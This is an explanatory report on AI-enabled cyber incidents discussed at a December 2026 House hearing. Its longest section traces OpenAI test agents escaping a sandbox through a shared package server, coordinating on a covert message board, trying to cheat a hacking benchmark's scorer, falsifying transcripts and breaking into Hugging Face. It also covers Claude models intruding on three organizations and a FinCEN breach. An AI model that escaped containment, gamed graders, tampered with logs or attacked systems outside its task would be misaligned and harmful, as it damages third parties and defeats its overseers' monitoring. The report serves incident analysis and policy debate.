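# The cyber incidents and technology outage in Nick Leiserson's House Oversight testimony of December 2, 2026

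## The hearing of December 2, 2026 and what Leiserson presented

On the afternoon of December 2, 2026, two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives held a joint hearing on cyber incidents that involve artificial intelligence. In a cyber incident, someone or something accesses, damages or disrupts a computer system without permission. For most of the history of computing, the intruder was a person, or a program doing what a person had written it to do. But Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports that in the six months before the hearing, AI models belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers carried out a series of hacks, many of which no human had requested.

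Nick Leiserson, one of the four witnesses, works on cybersecurity policy at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank. He presented three recent cyber incidents and one recent technology outage. An outage is a loss of service from any cause, with or without an attacker. People responding to either kind of event have to ask what AI did, how anyone could tell, what to do next and whom to inform.

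### Two subcommittees and four witnesses

The hearing was titled "Defend, Detect, Disclose: Responding to AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents". The House Oversight Committee's notice, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), lists two subcommittees as hosts, one on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation and the other on economic growth, energy policy and regulatory affairs. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the first, and Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, chairs the second, according to press releases that Targeted News Service carried. Both subcommittees belong to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, the House's main investigative committee.

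The members divided roughly by party. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Mace suggested private organizations may need to lead in strengthening safeguards. Burlison wanted to hear where existing law falls short before Congress writes more of it. He also doubted that a rule that takes two or three years to develop would still fit the technology when it took effect. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, argued that a company that builds a model capable of such breaches has to secure the systems it operates, and cannot leave gaps and then claim the model was too strong to control.

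Sam Rubin is senior vice president of consulting and threat intelligence at Unit 42, the part of the security company Palo Alto Networks that gets called in after break-ins. He told the members that network defenders face too much data, moving too fast, for humans to spot an attack and react in time. He argued that they need AI that can find and contain attacks autonomously, and that too few organizations have adopted it. His employer sells such products, so he has a stake in the advice. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress and has no product to sell, makes part of the same case. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, credits generative AI with helping defenders find flaws in source code and work through large amounts of network information quickly.

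The other two witnesses talked mostly about AI developers. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, was once chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He objected to describing the recent hacks as AI "going rogue". He said the hacks "trace back to human decisions" because people had designed the test environments, issued the passwords and keys, set the objectives and supervised the runs. The law, he said, can hold those people to a standard of reasonable care. He would rely first on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which already lets the agency investigate how AI developers protect data. If regulators concluded that current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm, he would have the FTC define a duty to reduce grave risks.

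Morgan Plummer, vice president of policy design and delivery at the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted Congress to act before harm occurred by requiring developers of the strongest models to test them for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators and give independent evaluators access. Chilson and Plummer are closer than the party lines around them suggest, since both hold the developer responsible, but they disagree on timing. Chilson's approach relies on the threat of being held responsible to make developers careful, which works only if someone discovers a failure and can trace it to a choice the developer made. Plummer's approach depends less on establishing fault afterwards, but someone has to know in advance which tests are worth requiring.

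On December 3 the full committee's chairman, James Comer, issued a summary of the hearing under the headline that the federal government "must adapt" to such incidents. Targeted News Service also carried the summary. The House Homeland Security Committee takes up the subject on December 10 in *Not If, But When*, a hearing on frontier AI and encryption.

### Leiserson's testimony

Leiserson is president of IST's Center for Advancing Cybersecurity. In January 2026 he was still the institute's senior vice president for policy, according to Medill on the Hill's *Congress aims for more active cybersecurity policy* (2026). Before joining IST he worked in the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates federal cybersecurity policy.

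His center works largely on behalf of organizations that struggle to defend themselves, usually because they lack money. It runs a task force on ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), a coalition to defend schools, and a project on infrastructure essential to communities. A newer effort addresses AI-driven disruption of operators the center calls "cyber-poor," which perform life-safety functions with little money or staff for security.

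In his written testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership: Meeting the New Era of AI-Enabled Cyber Risk*, Leiserson (2026) used three cyber incidents and a technology outage to illustrate the challenges facing cybersecurity today. IST's summary of the testimony gives the number of cases but does not name them, and neither does White's account of the hearing, so the events in the sections below may or may not be among his four. The intrusion into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software, comes first because the hearing dealt with it. The breach of a US Treasury system and the technology outages of November 2026 are events of the two kinds he described, and other intrusions of 2026 are included for comparison.

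His recommendations are easier to establish, at least in outline. Leiserson asked for better incident reporting, meaning that companies tell a government body when they suffer a cyber incident. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) for this purpose in 2022 and gave the job to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defense agency. Leiserson told the subcommittees that until the law is in operation, incidents at private companies "might be reported in some soda straw way", like a large scene viewed through a drinking straw. For example, if five companies suffered the same intrusion in one week and each told only its own insurer, nobody would be able to see that all five had been affected.

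He also said that the government "needs to stand in" for the many organizations that lack the means to respond to threats. He asked Congress for leadership to "shore up our institutions" and prepare the country for "the coming storm". He considers the need for that leadership greater now than at any other time in his career.

Leiserson had already raised his worry about institutions in January, when he told Medill on the Hill that cybersecurity was traditionally nonpartisan, with each administration building on the last one's work. He saw a significant break under President Trump, in implementation and budgets. In light of that interview, his December testimony seems to be a complaint more about capacity than strategy. On this reading, Washington broadly knows what it wants to do but has been cutting the resources it needs to do it.

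None of these measures is specific to AI. A reporting system and help for a small water utility would have been just as useful against human extortionists ten years ago. This breadth is an advantage because the victim of an intrusion usually doesn't know at the start whether an AI was involved, and a measure that helps only once that is known will often come too late. It could also be seen as a weakness, since AI developers were the main subject of the afternoon and Plummer had a list of requirements for them.

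### Agents, sandboxes and patches

Much of the confusion about these events comes from loosely used terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as new ones appear. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running programs or using websites. GAO similarly describes an agent as able to create content, like any generative AI, but also to operate autonomously on complex tasks and make decisions as conditions change.

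An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes a command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next command. This can go on for hours. The person who set the goal may never look at the steps in between, which is how an agent can end up breaking into a system that nobody told it to touch.

Developers test how well their models can hack by having them try it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep whatever runs in it away from outside systems. The sandbox might contain a few imitation company servers and a secret file for the model to retrieve. It fails if someone leaves an internet connection open, if a password inside it also works on a real system, or if the software that isolates it has a flaw.

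Sandboxes matter more in these tests than elsewhere because the other safeguards are often off. Examiners can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. Johnson reported that Chilson and METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, have both attributed the recent hacks in part to developers deliberately lowering their technical guardrails during testing. Without refusals, the sandbox may be the only thing preventing a capable model from reaching outside computers.

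A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that an attacker can use. One attack that GAO describes, from February 2026, used weaknesses in setup rather than errors in code. The attacker got into devices with stolen login details because the owners had weak passwords and had not switched on a second login check.

Where the code is at fault, the remedy is a patch, a software change that fixes the vulnerability. Whoever found the flaw tells the software's maker. This is called vulnerability disclosure, and it differs from incident reporting because there may have been no incident. The maker then writes and publishes the patch, and every organization that uses the software has to test and install it. A flaw is a zero-day while attackers can use it and the maker has no fix. Publishing the patch ends that stage, but attackers can then compare the old code with the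 new, work out where the flaw was, and look for organizations that have not yet installed the fix.

A cyber incident involves someone acting without permission, while an outage is any event that stops systems from working. An intruder who copies a company's files for six months causes an incident but no outage, and a faulty update that stops a hospital's computers causes an outage without any intruder. Ransomware usually causes both. The distinction matters to the person on duty because the symptoms may look alike in the first hour but call for different responses. After a bad update, it makes sense to undo it and restart the machines as fast as possible, but after an intrusion the same haste can wipe out traces that investigators need.

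### Four ways AI can enter an event

AI can act on its own in the sense that an agent given a legitimate task can choose to break into a system to complete it, and can choose which system. People still built the test and started it, as Chilson pointed out. The agent's choice matters legally because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorized computer access, makes a party criminally liable only if that party specifically intended the access. Such intent is hard to find in an engineer who never asked for the break-in. Lawmakers and lawyers were already arguing over that gap in October, as Johnson (2026) described in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

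AI can also help a human attacker. In the February case, the attacker had little skill and made up for it with several commercial AI services. In June 2026, according to GAO, another attacker set several agents to work in a kind of laboratory for malicious software. The agents searched published security research for new techniques, matched them to known frameworks, tried them against different security products in test environments and reported the results. GAO took both cases from industry reporting and did not investigate them itself, so the details depend on the security companies' own accounts. The agents in the June case worked with a lot of independence, but they did what their owner wanted. Telling a runaway agent from a criminal's tool therefore requires knowing what the human asked for, not just how autonomous the agent was.

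A third possibility is that AI contributes to an outage without a break-in and without touching the system that fails. AI finds a vulnerability, and everyone who uses the software must then repair it in a hurry. In a letter of November 17, 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that AI can find weaknesses and help attackers exploit them faster than many organizations can respond. They wrote that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026). An operator can install the patch untested and risk an outage, or test it properly and stay exposed in the meantime.

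AI may also have played no part. People still break into computers and ship bad updates without its help. The starting assumption for any particular event should be that AI wasn't involved, because after six months of headlines about AI hacks it is tempting to see one everywhere. The speed of an attack, or the fact that the victim is an AI company, is weak evidence that AI was involved.

Real events can combine these. An AI may find a flaw that a person then exploits, and the rush to patch it may take down a service at a company the attacker did not target. Even a simple case can be hard for the victim to classify, because the victim sees only logins and requests, while the instructions that would explain them are in the records of whoever ran the agent. Several US banks already have a mild form of this problem. AI agents are accessing accounts at these banks, and Greig and Smalley report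 that the banks have said they cannot tell whether an agent is rogue or acting for a customer.

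## The intrusion into Hugging Face by AI models under test

Hugging Face is a website where people publish AI models, datasets for training and testing them, and small applications that anyone can try. A programmer who needs a translation model will often download one there rather than build their own. This requires trust, because an intruder who replaced a popular model with a doctored copy could run code on the computers of everyone who downloaded the copy.

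In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), this was apparently among the first known attacks that an AI agent carried out itself. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack, and nobody there had told them to attack Hugging Face.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and said its checks had found its published software packages clean. It still advised users to replace their access tokens, the secret strings that let a program log in on someone's behalf. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI disclosed that on July 13 the agents had altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They submitted the change as a draft, which automatically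 triggered a run of their code, but the change did not go beyond the draft stage.

Chilson discussed the case by name at the December hearing. Whether it was also one of Leiserson's three incidents remains unconfirmed.

### Whose models they were

In an account of the hearing, Johnson attributes the hack to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' own reports support only the claim about OpenAI. OpenAI has identified two models, both its own. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale that same month. The other, a prototype for internal research that OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of the hack. In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left open whether more of the company's models had taken part, but the August report put the number at two.

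Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The company found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The two it had reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to contact the third. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its intruder and publicly disclosed the intrusion two weeks earlier. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

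The confusion may come from the models used in the defense. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). That article covers the attacking and defending models under a single subheading about models "involved" from the two companies, which is easy to misread.

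### The test and the early warnings

The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and, as proof, retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects.

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. They needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from outside and stores copies. The Artifactory server could reach the internet, and many agents shared it, using the same login. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the outside world and from each other, and both kinds of isolation depended on Artifactory.

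OpenAI had lowered its other safeguards for the test. The filters that block dangerous hacking requests from customers were not running. The models were less likely to refuse requests and lacked the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's commercial coding agents to stay within bounds. No second model reviewed risky actions before they happened.

| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet through Artifactory |
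| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory; a security alert follows, and the test continues |
| July 4–6 | Artifactory fails; OpenAI finds the compromise, rebuilds the server and tells JFrog about the flaw |
| July 7–8 | Hacking tests resume, and agents reach the internet again |
| July 10 | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset |
| July 11 | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, then run their own commands there |
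| July 12 | Agents gain control over several groups of servers and copy private files |
| July 13 | Agents copy source code; Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public and says it has reported the intrusion to law enforcement |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | The two companies match their evidence |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |

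The events that led to the attack began two months earlier, in ordinary training. On May 8 an agent was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open the online files its task referred to. It tried to break through Artifactory to get them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, deliberately left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and replied, and the server gradually became a message board. These agents had office and research tasks, so a hacking assignment can't fully explain what came later.

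Around May 26 an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. A month later agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognized that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop.

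The agents kept Artifactory so busy that it failed late on July 4, which finally interrupted their activity. The people repairing it found the compromise. OpenAI rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login from new tests and reported the flaw to JFrog within a day or so of the discovery. Vulnerability disclosure worked as it should, but a report like this concerns the flaw, and it did not warn the companies that the agents might attack next. The leaders of the incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another. Testing resumed on July 7.

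### Six days on the message board

Agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8. That evening, one of them started a new message board on the rebuilt server. It no longer had the old login, so it wrote its messages as folder names, which required no more permission than installing a package.

Much of what is known about the next few days comes from two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, who spent six days at OpenAI reading the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. METR bases its descriptions of what an agent believed on the agent's chain of thought, the text a model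 writes as it works through a problem.

Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved. ExploitGym acknowledges that some of its exercises may be impossible, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Given impossible tasks and no graceful way to give up, the agents looked for ways to cheat.

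Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the correct flag without breaking into anything. But they concluded from the research paper about the test that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days trying to defeat this second check, which OpenAI had never switched on. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents whose runs were nearly over for experiments likely to ruin their remaining chance of success.

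METR concludes that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI (2026) first said, in its statement of July 21, that the models were seeking the test's solutions, and the August report also describes them as looking for answers online. In either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. METR's explanation of what they were looking for is more persuasive because it rests on the agents' own messages, and because agents that could already generate the flags had little use for an answer key. It still warrants caution because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls unreliable, OpenAI chose the dates under study and could redact private information, and nobody could question the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away.

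The attack began with login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed in public. An agent collected 14 sets that still worked. Early on July 11 an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. When Hugging Face's servers processed it, they returned some of their own secrets, including passwords for internal systems. That afternoon another agent got the servers to run its commands. Within the next 13 hours the agents went from a single process on one machine to administrator-level control in several clusters, which are groups of linked servers.

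By the end, the models had run code on 41 of the machines that process datasets. They had also taken credentials for the company's private network and its internal messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. From one user's account they copied a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, another hacking test.

During the intrusion, the models used accounts on four other services. An agent also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for the attack. Nobody broke into Modal itself.

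Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that most failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), told Forlini that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The agents evidently took some care not to break things, but they did read other people's files.

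### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. It uses an AI model to sort security signals, and it found the attack when several signals indicated the same thing. The company cut off access on July 13, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and closed the flaws that had let the agents in. The attack had run over a weekend. Among other improvements, Hugging Face announced that serious alerts would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this attack took longer.

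The defenders also had some luck, because the attack had already lost much of its force when Hugging Face shut it down. METR found that many agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified, ended around the start of July 12, but it does not know why.

Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by having AI agents analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Commercial models had refused because the analysis meant feeding them real attack commands, and their safeguards, of the kind OpenAI had removed for its test, could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a model of their own ready in advance.

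Hugging Face could not establish where the agents came from. In its July 16 disclosure, the company correctly described a swarm of autonomous agents, probably built on software for security research. It suggested that the model behind them was either a commercial one that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or a downloadable one without restrictions. It did not mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own model.

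OpenAI also did not suspect its own models when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged odd activity in the company's research network, where agents were breaking into more systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between the alert and 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

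On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stashed on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face recognized two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced after the break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. By combining their evidence, the two companies settled within a day what neither had worked out alone in a week.

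In its July 21 statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. This is only loosely true, because the alert concerned later events inside OpenAI, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and the company made the connection partly because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The Decoder put the delay between the first misbehavior and OpenAI's realization at a week or more. By OpenAI's own dates, it was twelve days counting from July 8 and far longer counting from May. In a July 31 letter requesting a briefing, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) raised the failure to detect and stop the activity in real time as a concern separate from the escape.

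OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chains of thought and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, since the agents were open about their plans, but OpenAI revised the system with this incident in mind. The failure on June 27 also came after detection, when staff had the alert, understood much of it and let the run go on. OpenAI now also expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, which addresses that mistake more directly.

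The records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of 96 transcripts, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases it saw were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, though it could not rule out having missed better ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since METR was working from transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Investigators of such an incident would be wise to keep a second record that the agents can't reach, such as network logs.

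The companies disclosed the breach quickly once they knew what had happened. Hugging Face went public three days after cutting off access, and OpenAI did so one day after recognizing its own role. But OpenAI did not name Artifactory as its agents' way out until July 28, when it also disclosed that they had used accounts on four other services. It is less clear when the government learned of the breach. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI understood its role, but Forlini could not establish whether or when that happened.

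### Rogue models or human decisions

"Rogue" caught on quickly as a word for what the models had done. Chan (2026) used it within days in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A Senate subcommittee used it in the title of a hearing on September 30, *Rogue AI* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026).

Nobody asked for the attack, and the agents' chains of thought show that they recognized it as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined in because it might help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. METR's findings in August make it very hard to believe Forlini's suggestion in July that the AI did not know it was hacking.

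There is little sign, though, that the agents had goals of their own, which the word "rogue" also suggests. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record.

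Chilson argues instead that human decisions were behind the incident. OpenAI's report supports this on sandboxes, credentials, objectives and supervision. The sandboxes depended on one shared server with a path to the internet. The agents used a shared login to build their first message board, and then to make themselves administrators. The objectives included tasks that no model had ever solved. Staff let a run continue after an alert in June, and the company restarted its hacking tests in July, two days after finding that agents had taken over the server.

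Training was also a factor. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. In one exercise, an agent broke into the place where the hidden answer was stored and copied it. The training process rewarded the result, which made similar behavior more likely. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased during training.

The danger was foreseeable. Expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack, according to *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026). That showed only ability, and the better evidence that the models might actually try was in OpenAI's own records from May onward. Besides the Artifactory escapes, OpenAI described another incident the day before it admitted its role. It had paused a different pre-release model that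 escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026).

Lowering the safeguards was also a human decision, and preliminary results from OpenAI's follow-up experiments suggest that it mattered a great deal. When the company gave models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. A hacking test can't be run with every safeguard on, so a developer who removes them needs a much stronger sandbox, which OpenAI didn't have.

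Chilson is therefore right about responsibility, but his account is weaker as an explanation of why the agents exploited the opening they had. Anthropic's incidents are a useful comparison because roughly the same human error led to different behavior in three Claude models. Through a misunderstanding with a contractor, the test machines had internet access although the models had been told they did not. When signs appeared that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that everything was simulated, and a newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, and it has an interest in showing that its models are improving.

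Human decisions also shape a model's character, but they are not the sort of decision that Chilson listed. An engineer can disconnect a server from the internet today and check that it worked. No one yet knows how to train a model that will reliably stop when it gets into someone else's network, so for now the containment has to work even when the model tries to get around it. OpenAI has acted on both the containment and the model. It removed Artifactory from its test environment, put new layers of isolation around high-risk tests, and stopped all training and use of the prototype.

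Politicians have mostly agreed with Chilson about who is responsible for the intrusion, if not about the remedy. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leadership "reckless". Hawley proposed the rule "if you break it, you pay for it" for developers at the hearing on September 30, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend.

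Criminal liability is harder to establish because federal law requires intent. But on September 29, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a civil suit against OpenAI under California's computer-access law, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group is seeking not money but a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit but accepts that the breach was a serious incident.

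## The breach of a US Treasury system

On November 24, 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspected financial crime, announced that someone had gained "unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems". It did not name the systems or the intruder. Congress was discussing the breach at the start of December, but it is much harder to follow than the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, about which the two companies published enough to trace events almost hour by hour.

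The breach came up at a House hearing a week later. There is no public evidence that AI was involved, although press coverage of the hearing grouped the breach with AI-powered attacks.

### What the intruder may have reached

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires financial institutions to give the government information about their customers. It is central to US policy against money laundering, as Otto explained in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (2026). Banks, credit unions, brokerages and casinos file several kinds of report through FinCEN's online system. In a suspicious activity report, a bank describes a transaction that it thinks may be connected with crime. These reports go into a database that supports criminal, tax and national security investigations. A currency transaction report records a large movement of cash. FinCEN also receives beneficial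 ownership reports, which name the people who really own or control a company.

Suspicious activity reports are sensitive because they can name people who have not been charged with a crime, and US law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has filed one. A money launderer who could read the reports would learn which bank was suspicious and could move the money before investigators arrived. Someone who could alter the reports might delete one.

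The phrase "limited subset" is therefore vague. The Treasury Department's *Treasury FinCEN Lapse Plan*, which sets out what FinCEN keeps running when its funding lapses, gives four examples of systems that law enforcement and intelligence agencies rely on. Two receive filings, one for Bank Secrecy Act reports and one for beneficial ownership. The other two, FinCEN Query and Advanced Analytics, are for searching and analyzing those filings, judging by their names. An intruder on a server that only receives filings might see a few days' worth of reports, while one with an investigator's access to the search tool might see years of them.

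The most informative official statement came from a FinCEN spokesperson cited in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026). The spokesperson said that the FBI and CISA had joined the investigation and that investigators had no evidence of a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act or beneficial ownership databases. The lack of evidence is encouraging, but the statement came within a day of the announcement, when investigators may not have looked everywhere yet. Reports also pass through the filing system before they reach a database, so someone could in principle read them on their way in without touching the databases. Otto noted that FinCEN had not said whether the intruder took or changed any data.

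### From filing trouble to a breach notice

The first sign of a problem came on November 18, when companies that handle filings for banks found that their automated batch submissions to FinCEN had stopped, according to reporting by The Deep Dive summarized in *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026). These submissions use Secure Data Transfer Mode (SDTM), a channel through which an institution's computers send reports in bulk. On November 20, FinCEN posted an alert about a disruption to SDTM. It didn't publicly mention an intrusion until the evening of November 24, when it put a notice at the top of its filing website.

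Most of the dates that would show how well FinCEN handled the breach are missing.

| Event | Date (2026) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder gets in | Unknown | FinCEN has not said |
| Batch filing stops | November 18 | Filing companies; FinCEN's deadline relief also starts here |
| FinCEN announces a batch filing disruption | November 20 | FinCEN alert |
| FinCEN discovers the intrusion | Unknown, no later than November 24 | Date of the breach notice |
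| FinCEN takes some systems offline | Unknown, no later than November 24 | Breach notice, which gives no date for the step |
| Banks and the public learn of the intrusion | November 24 | Breach notice |
| FBI and CISA are investigating | By November 25 | FinCEN spokesperson |
| Treasury formally notifies Congress | Unknown | No date made public |
| House members discuss the breach with bank regulators | December 1 | Public hearing |

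FinCEN has not said whether the intrusion caused the filing trouble, so it is hard to judge how quickly it reacted. It may have found the intruder by November 18 and switched off the batch channel itself, which would mean it contained the damage promptly but let banks spend six days dealing with what looked like a technical fault. Or the intruder may have broken something, and staff may have found the intrusion while looking for the fault, much as OpenAI's staff did when their Artifactory server failed in July. The two events could also be unrelated.

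The scope of the disruption slightly favors a deliberate shutdown. On November 24 FinCEN also issued an order that gave affected filers more time. Markovic (2026), in *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty*, inferred from the order that the disruption had affected SDTM as well as the services for filing beneficial ownership reports and updating FinCEN identifiers, which FinCEN issues to individuals. Several services are more likely to stop together if someone turns them off, but a fault in a shared server would have the same effect.

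In the order, FinCEN attributed the delays to "a service disruption" and did not mention a cyberattack. That term was accurate if FinCEN had not yet established the cause. But a compliance officer who read only the order would have learned that reports could be late, without learning that there had been an intruder at the agency that receives them. A bank whose computers connect directly to FinCEN's has more reason than most to want that information, because it may want to replace the credentials it uses for the connection and check its own logs.

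Hugging Face also took a few days to disclose its incident, but it told users to replace their access tokens. FinCEN's notice, in the wording that ABC News published in *Treasury's FinCEN says 'cybersecurity incident' includes 'unauthorized access' of some systems* (2026), gave banks no steps to take. FinCEN told them that the filing website was still operating and that some services might be unavailable. It may have given the affected institutions more detail privately, as agencies sometimes do, but it hasn't said so.

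FinCEN did better at keeping the work going. It left the website up while it took other systems offline, and it directed banks to a telephone hotline for suspicions that law enforcement needed to hear about quickly. Filers have until December 30 to submit anything that was due between November 18 and December 29. Among banks and other financial institutions, the extension covers only those that were already using SDTM on November 18. As Constantin pointed out, they must still monitor transactions for signs of crime.

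Under the extension, a report due on November 18 can arrive six weeks late without penalty. Banks will use the hotline only for cases they already recognize as urgent. Investigators will therefore take longer to find patterns that show up only when they compare routine reports from several banks.

Banks also answer to their own supervisors, who could have punished them for lateness even after FinCEN had excused it. Four agencies removed that risk on November 25: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; the Federal Reserve; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC); and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA). According to Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026), they promised not to cite institutions for violations that resulted from the disruption, to the same extent as FinCEN's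 relief. They also adopted in advance any changes FinCEN might make to its terms, so banks would not have to wait for the agencies to announce them separately. The four agencies acted within a day, and they too called the cause a service disruption.

### No sign of AI

FinCEN has not attributed the breach to AI or described how it was carried out, so nobody outside the investigation can say which steps an AI might have performed. The suggestion that AI was involved seems to have come from two associations, both weak evidence.

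FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026), which covered the December 1 hearing, opened with the claim that AI-powered attacks were multiplying around the world and had "hit especially close to home". The quoted phrase linked to FinCEN's breach notice, which does not mention AI. The article doesn't report any official or lawmaker calling the FinCEN breach an AI attack, though a reader could easily think that officials had.

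The FinCEN breach has also been associated with a breach at the CIA. News of the CIA breach broke on the same Tuesday as FinCEN's notice, along with reports that at least two other spy agencies had lost unclassified information. Otto found it unclear whether the incidents were related, and the only connection on the public record is the date. Greig wrote that, according to The New York Times and NextGov, the hackers in the CIA case were suspected of using Artex, a Chinese-made platform that works with any large language model and automates several stages of a break-in. If the same people broke into FinCEN, they might well have used Artex there too.

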